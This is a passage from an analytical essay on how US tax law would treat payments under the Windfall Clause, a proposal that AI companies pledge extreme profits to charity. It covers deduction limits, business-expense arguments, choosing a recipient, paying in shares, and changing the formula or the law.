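The promise could also appear in the accounts before it brings any tax benefit. Ramiro, another commenter on the EA Forum post, checked with accountants and thought that international accounting standards would not even require a firm to disclose a remote windfall. Once payments became likely, though, the firm might have to record an expense, and it generally could not take the tax deduction until it paid.

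### Foreign profits and the minimum tax

The Clause would apply to the profits of the whole corporate group, including foreign subsidiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an explanation of a system that Congress largely ended in 2017, in which US tax on foreign profits was not due until the company brought them home. American parent companies now pay tax on most of their foreign subsidiaries' profits as they arise, usually at a reduced rate. The ceiling is calculated before subtracting the deduction that produces this reduced rate, so these profits can count toward it in full. If the group has a foreign parent, however, much of its profit may never appear on a US tax return. That profit would increase what the group owes under the Clause without raising the US ceiling.

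Very large corporations also face the corporate alternative minimum tax, which is 15 percent of an adjusted version of the profit in their financial statements. They pay it only to the extent that it exceeds their regular tax. Charitable gifts already reduce that profit, and the statute does not appear to add them back, so a gift should lower this tax with no floor or ceiling on the amount that counts.

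If the $5 trillion firm's taxable income equaled its profit, the minimum tax would not affect it, because its regular tax would be $958 billion and its minimum tax only $677 billion. If its taxable income were $2.5 trillion, its regular tax would be $478 billion, so it would owe the higher minimum tax. Its payment under the Clause would then save it 15 cents per dollar, or $73 billion, and the deduction limits would not change that year's bill. The limits could still affect later bills, because a company can credit minimum tax against its regular tax in future years.

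### Today's profits

O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, Saudi Aramco, with profits above 0.1 percent of GWP in 2018. They put Apple, the most profitable technology company, at about 0.06 percent. Both figures use profits after income tax. The Clause counts profits before tax, so the figures understate how close the companies were to owing something.

Several technology companies have since passed the threshold. Alphabet reported about $120 billion of pre-tax profit for 2024. GWP that year was about $111 trillion, so the threshold was about $111 billion. In their 2025 fiscal years, Apple earned about $133 billion before tax and Microsoft about $124 billion, against a threshold of roughly $117 billion. If they had signed a Windfall Clause, each company would have owed between about $50 million and $200 million for the year.

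A company would reach the ceiling only at much higher profits. In 2025, it would have needed about $1.2 trillion of profit, almost nine times what Apple earned, to enter the 20 percent bracket, and about $2.2 trillion for its payments to exceed 10 percent of its income.

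## Designs that could change the tax result

A firm that signs a Windfall Clause now can design its promise around the tax rules. It could try to deduct the payments as business costs, choose a recipient that secures the deduction, pay in shares, or adjust the formula. Congress could also raise the ceiling on charitable deductions. The calculations below use the same assumptions as the previous section.

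### Treating the payments as business expenses

Section 162 of the Code lets a company deduct its ordinary and necessary business costs, with no percentage limit. This route is older than the corporate charitable deduction. According to ICNL's *Corporate Philanthropy and Law in the United States*, Congress refused in 1918 to extend the charitable deduction to corporations, which could then deduct payments to charity only if they received a direct benefit in return.

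Under Section 162(b), a company cannot deduct a gift as a business expense if the gift fails to qualify for the charitable deduction only because of the percentage limits. In an example from an older version of the regulations, only $4,000 of a $5,000 gift is deductible as a charitable contribution, and the other $1,000 cannot be deducted as a business expense.

This bar applies only to real gifts. When the IRS updated the regulations in 2020, it described a transit company that pays a charitable hospital in return for a binding promise to treat its employees. The company has bought something, so it may be able to deduct the cost. Under *Treas. Reg. Section 1.162-15(a)*, a payment to a charity can be an expense if it relates directly to the company's business and the company reasonably expects a financial return "commensurate with the amount of the payment".

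One example in the regulations closely resembles a small Windfall Clause. A supermarket chain sets aside 1 percent of its sales each year for charities of its choice and advertises the program, expecting the goodwill to raise its revenue. It may deduct a $1,000 payment as a business expense. A signatory in the 1 percent bracket, where the floor denies it any charitable deduction, could similarly argue that its payment is a business expense. If Apple or Microsoft owed $100 million and publicized the payment well, a $100 million return would be believable.

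A return of $488 billion, the size of the payment in the $5 trillion example, would not be plausible. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. But if signing the Clause saved a lab 5 percent of a $2 billion payroll, the saving would be $100 million a year, and the payment would be almost 5,000 times as large.

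The firm's best reply would be to adapt the ex ante argument from corporate law and say that it made a fair bargain when it signed and is now paying a business debt. At a 10 percent discount rate, saving $100 million a year forever is worth about $1 billion today, close to the $1.08 billion expected cost of signing in 2019. But the regulation compares the return with the amount of the payment, and none of its examples involves a promise that was cheap to make and enormously expensive to keep. Relying on this argument would be a large risk.

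Calling the Clause a contract doesn't solve the tax problem either. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that distributors could promise to publicize the signatories' philanthropy and set up programs, which would make the Clause an ordinary binding contract. But contract law generally requires only that each side give something of value, however small, while the tax rule requires the company to expect a return in proportion to what it pays. A distributor's publicity would therefore have to be worth about $500 billion to a single firm, or half of the roughly $1 trillion that advertisers worldwide spend each year.

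Companies can also relabel a donation as a fee for using a charity's name and logo. The law firm Verrill's *"Donation" v. "Royalty"* describes this as an option after the 2025 act, because such fees are generally deductible without limit. The company then cannot advertise that it donated the money or require the charity to promote the company. A signatory would lose much of the goodwill that made signing worthwhile, and the license would still have to be worth the price.

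The tax argument conflicts with the one directors would make in a Delaware court. To defend the Clause against shareholders, they would stress how much the company gains from it. But in a 1979 ruling, the IRS described a charitable gift as a transfer made without expecting commensurate benefits. In *Ottawa Silica*, a case the IRS cites, a company gave land for a school and lost its deduction because it had reason to believe the school would raise the value of its other land. The benefit need not come from the charity, so a lower risk that governments will seize a signatory's profits might count. In the worst case, the expected benefits would be too large for the payment to be a gift and too small for it to be a business expense. Ordinary goodwill is unlikely to cause this, since nearly every corporate gift earns some.

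Under a safe harbor in the regulations, a corporation that receives a state tax credit in return for a cash gift may treat the gift as a business expense up to the amount of the credit. With an 80 percent credit, for example, $800 of a $1,000 gift qualifies. A state could help a signatory this way, but it would give up a dollar of its own revenue for every dollar that became deductible.

### Choosing the recipient

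The charitable deduction depends on who receives the money. *Charitable Contributions Deductions* (2020), a New York University outline, lists three conditions for the main class of recipients, besides a charitable purpose: they must be organized in the United States, must not improperly enrich their insiders, and must stay out of political campaigns.

A corporation may deduct a gift to a "trust, chest, fund, or foundation" only if the recipient will use the money within the United States or its possessions. The list leaves out charities that are corporations. *Domestic Organizations with Foreign Operations*, a 1983 IRS training text, explains that the IRS therefore allows a deduction for a company's gift to an American charitable corporation that spends the money abroad. The IRS ruling on this dates from 1969, and the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show no later change to the part of the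 statute it interprets.

A distributor with global aims should therefore be a US nonprofit corporation, but it does not need to do much in the United States. The training text describes a Delaware nonprofit that ran a Montessori school in Paris and had no American employees or activities apart from some fundraising. The IRS called it a shell for sending money overseas, but in 1980 the Tax Court held that gifts to it were deductible because the law restricts only where a charity is incorporated.

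The American charity must actually control the money, though. If its charter obliges it to forward everything to a foreign organization, the IRS treats the foreign organization as the true recipient and denies the deduction. In *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966), an American charity raised money for a foreign charity's project. The IRS allowed the deduction because the American board had approved the project, required accounts of the spending, and could refuse to make the grant.

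O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors, which these rules affect very differently.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, in which expert managers make grants to whichever projects would improve welfare most. This design fits the rules well because the managers have the discretion that the IRS wants to see. The clause could also guarantee some spending in every country, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, provided the managers still choose the projects.

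The Windfall Trust, with every living person as an equal beneficiary, fits the deduction rules worst. A corporation can deduct gifts to a trust only if they are used within the United States, where about 4 percent of the beneficiaries live. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest setting up several trusts in different countries to protect against expropriation, but gifts to the foreign ones would not be deductible. A nonprofit corporation could distribute the money without the limit on foreign use, but it would still be unclear whether equal payments to rich and poor are charitable. The trust might also buy the firm or its assets and so return some of the money to investors, which would make the original payment look less like a gift.

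The AI for Good Fund has an oversight body that finances several "pods", groups that apply AI to problems such as health and infrastructure. Gifts to an American oversight body could be deductible, because it decides which pods to fund and can close them. If the signatory paid foreign pods directly, it would lose the deduction. O'Keefe and colleagues would also let the signatory meet part of its obligation in kind, for instance with access to its AI systems, but US law generally gives no charitable deduction for the value of donated services.

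They also say that a distributor could pass the money to national governments if governments would spend it better. That may create a tax problem too, because the IRS ruled in several unpublished cases that direct grants to foreign governments do not serve charitable purposes.

A firm can deduct its payment only if the recipient qualifies, but choosing a qualifying recipient doesn't raise the limits on the deduction. The $5 trillion firm saves $92 billion in tax by deducting its payment. If the recipient didn't qualify, the firm would lose that whole saving, which is nearly nine times what the percentage limits cost it. To qualify, though, a body meant to serve the whole world must be organized under the law of one country, whose government could later put pressure on it.

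### Paying in shares

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider obligations paid in shares, which a nonprofit would receive if the firm's profits or market value passed a certain level. Google is a modest precedent. Before it sold shares to the public in 2004, it said it would give its foundation about 1 percent of its equity and profits, and it followed through the next year.

A company that donates its own new shares can generally deduct their market value, within the same limits as cash. Shares issued at signing may be worth little, so the deduction is small and the limits hardly matter. If the firm later becomes enormously profitable, it pays the distributor dividends out of profit that has already been taxed. The table compares three ways of giving a distributor $488 billion in a year from the firm with $5 trillion of profit.

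| Method | Tax saved that year | Cost to other shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash payment | $92 billion | $396 billion |
| New shares of the same value, issued that year | $92 billion | $396 billion |
| Dividends on a 12.4 percent stake issued at signing | $0 | $488 billion |

The dividend row assumes that the firm pays out all its after-tax profit. With early shares, the firm avoids the ceiling only by giving up the deduction, which in this example is worth far more than the ceiling costs.

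A single large issue of shares after the windfall would exceed the deduction limit. If investors valued the firm at ten times its after-tax profit, in line with the 10 percent cost of capital used earlier, a 10 percent stake would be worth $3.95 trillion. The firm could deduct $450 billion in the first year and the same in each of the next five, for a total of $2.7 trillion, and the rest would expire.

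Options would have a different problem. The IRS has treated a gift of an option as deductible only when the charity exercises it, so an option worth little when issued at signing could count as a huge gift in a single later year.

The OpenAI Foundation is an example of an early stake. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 percent of the company, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which works a little like a Windfall Clause. The foundation's percentage shrinks as the company issues shares to new investors. If OpenAI earned $5 trillion before tax and paid out everything left after tax, a 26 percent holder would receive about $1 trillion, more than twice what the Windfall Function would require.

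This stake differed from a donation by a signatory because the foundation already controlled OpenAI and had rights to its profits. OpenAI might be unable to avoid the tax on dividends by giving the foundation cash instead. In 1968, the IRS ruled that a company's payments to the charity that owned all its stock were dividends. OpenAI has other shareholders, so the ruling doesn't settle its case.

Another limit applies to private foundations, which usually get their money from one or a few donors. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. This limit doesn't apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one, but a distributor that depended on one signatory could easily count as a private foundation.

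O'Keefe and colleagues recommend nonvoting shares, which a private foundation may own in larger amounts if its insiders hold no more than 20 percent of the votes. Nonvoting shares would not help at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and would count as an insider of any foundation to which Meta was a major donor. The foundation would normally have five years to sell the shares it held above the limit.

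Larks, in the discussion under *FHI Report*, doubts that paying in shares instead of cash changes anything important. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can sell $1 billion of new stock to raise it, and a company that must issue stock can buy back the same amount with cash. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested that payments in equity would let a signatory sell new investors preferred shares with a better claim on windfall profits. Larks answers that seniority matters mainly in bankruptcy, when the firm would owe nothing under the Clause anyway, whereas investors worry about how much the Clause takes when the company succeeds.

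The Clause could apply only to profits belonging to shares that existed when the company signed. Larks calculates that with 80 old shares and 10 new ones, a 50 percent obligation would fall to 44.4 percent of total profits. But a startup could escape the obligation by selling shares to investors and paying its staff in stock until the original shares were about 1 percent of the total, then buying back those original shares.

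O'Keefe replied that later feedback favored issuing "super-junior equity" at signing, when it would have little value, and holding it in trust. Such shares would rank behind all others. The distributor would then hold its claim before anyone knew who would earn a windfall, but Larks's dilemma would remain. The firm can reduce what it promised if new shares can dilute the junior equity, and if they can't, new investors bear the cost much as they would with cash.

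Larks's argument is about value, however, and shares may still be easier to enforce. Courts in England and other common law countries often consider damages sufficient when someone breaks a promise to pay money. If the firm broke its promise before the windfall arrived, a judge might think the windfall too speculative to award much. Some shares are unique, and a court is more likely to order the firm to hand those over. A distributor that already owns the shares needs no such order. Easier enforcement is a good reason to use shares, even though the tax result is worse.

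### Changing the formula or the law

The Windfall Function could use profit after tax, but if the brackets stayed the same, the payment would be much smaller. The $5 trillion firm has $3.95 trillion left after ordinary tax, so it would owe $278 billion instead of $488 billion.

A narrower adjustment would reduce each payment until it cost shareholders the same as a fully deductible one. The $5 trillion firm would pay about $475 billion, or $13 billion less. At $26.8 trillion of profit, the payment would fall from $4.85 trillion to $4.34 trillion. This would remove the extra cost to shareholders, and with it the added reason to avoid the Clause, but the distributor would bear that cost instead. The contract would also be harder to check, because outsiders can read a company's financial statements but usually not its tax return.

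O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a suitable tax could replace the payments. They would accept a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax, but not a poorly designed national one. Since a contract can hardly define this difference decades in advance, they propose letting a signatory petition an independent international body to decide whether a tax should replace all or part of the signatory's obligation. The extra US tax caused by the deduction limits would be a weak candidate, because it was not designed to share a windfall and goes to one government. The body would be an obvious target for lobbying, since a single decision could save a firm trillions of dollars.

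The most direct remedy would be for Congress to raise the ceiling. A 25 percent ceiling, which Congress allowed for certain gifts in 2020 and 2021, would cover a signatory's payments until its profits reached about 12.8 percent of GWP. The $26.8 trillion firm would then owe $56 billion of extra tax because of the floor, instead of $512 billion from the floor and current ceiling combined. A 50 percent ceiling would cover every payment the Windfall Function could require. Individuals can already deduct cash gifts to most public charities up to 60 percent of their income.

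But a larger deduction would use more public revenue to fund spending that private parties choose. For each dollar a signatory deducts, the Treasury loses 21 cents that Congress could have spent, perhaps on Americans who had lost their jobs to AI. The current rules cap this loss at 1.89 percent of the firm's taxable income, however much it gives. With a 25 percent ceiling, the Treasury would lose another $455 billion a year from the $26.8 trillion firm.

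The Clause's global purpose makes a subsidy harder to justify. In *Erselcuk v. Comm'r* (1958), the Tax Court quoted the reasoning behind the restriction on foreign charities: a deduction costs the government revenue, but charities relieve it of spending and promote the general welfare, while the country "derives no such benefit from gifts to foreign institutions". The law permits American charities to work abroad, but Congress might not want to subsidize this on the scale the Clause envisions.

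O'Keefe and colleagues concede that democratic taxation is often more legitimate than private giving, but argue that the best philanthropy often does more good per dollar than governments do, and that governments rarely fund the most cost-effective projects abroad. Shareholders would also supply 79 cents of every deductible dollar. Whether the deduction is worthwhile depends on how much weight Congress gives to people outside the United States and how far it trusts the distributor. Congress could set a higher limit only for distributors with strong public oversight, much as it already has special limits for donated food and conservation gifts.

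A higher ceiling would cost the Treasury little today, but Congress could lower it again if a windfall made it expensive. Under the adjusted formula, payments would rise or fall with the ceiling. A 25 percent ceiling would raise the $26.8 trillion firm's payment from $4.34 trillion to $4.78 trillion at no extra cost to shareholders.
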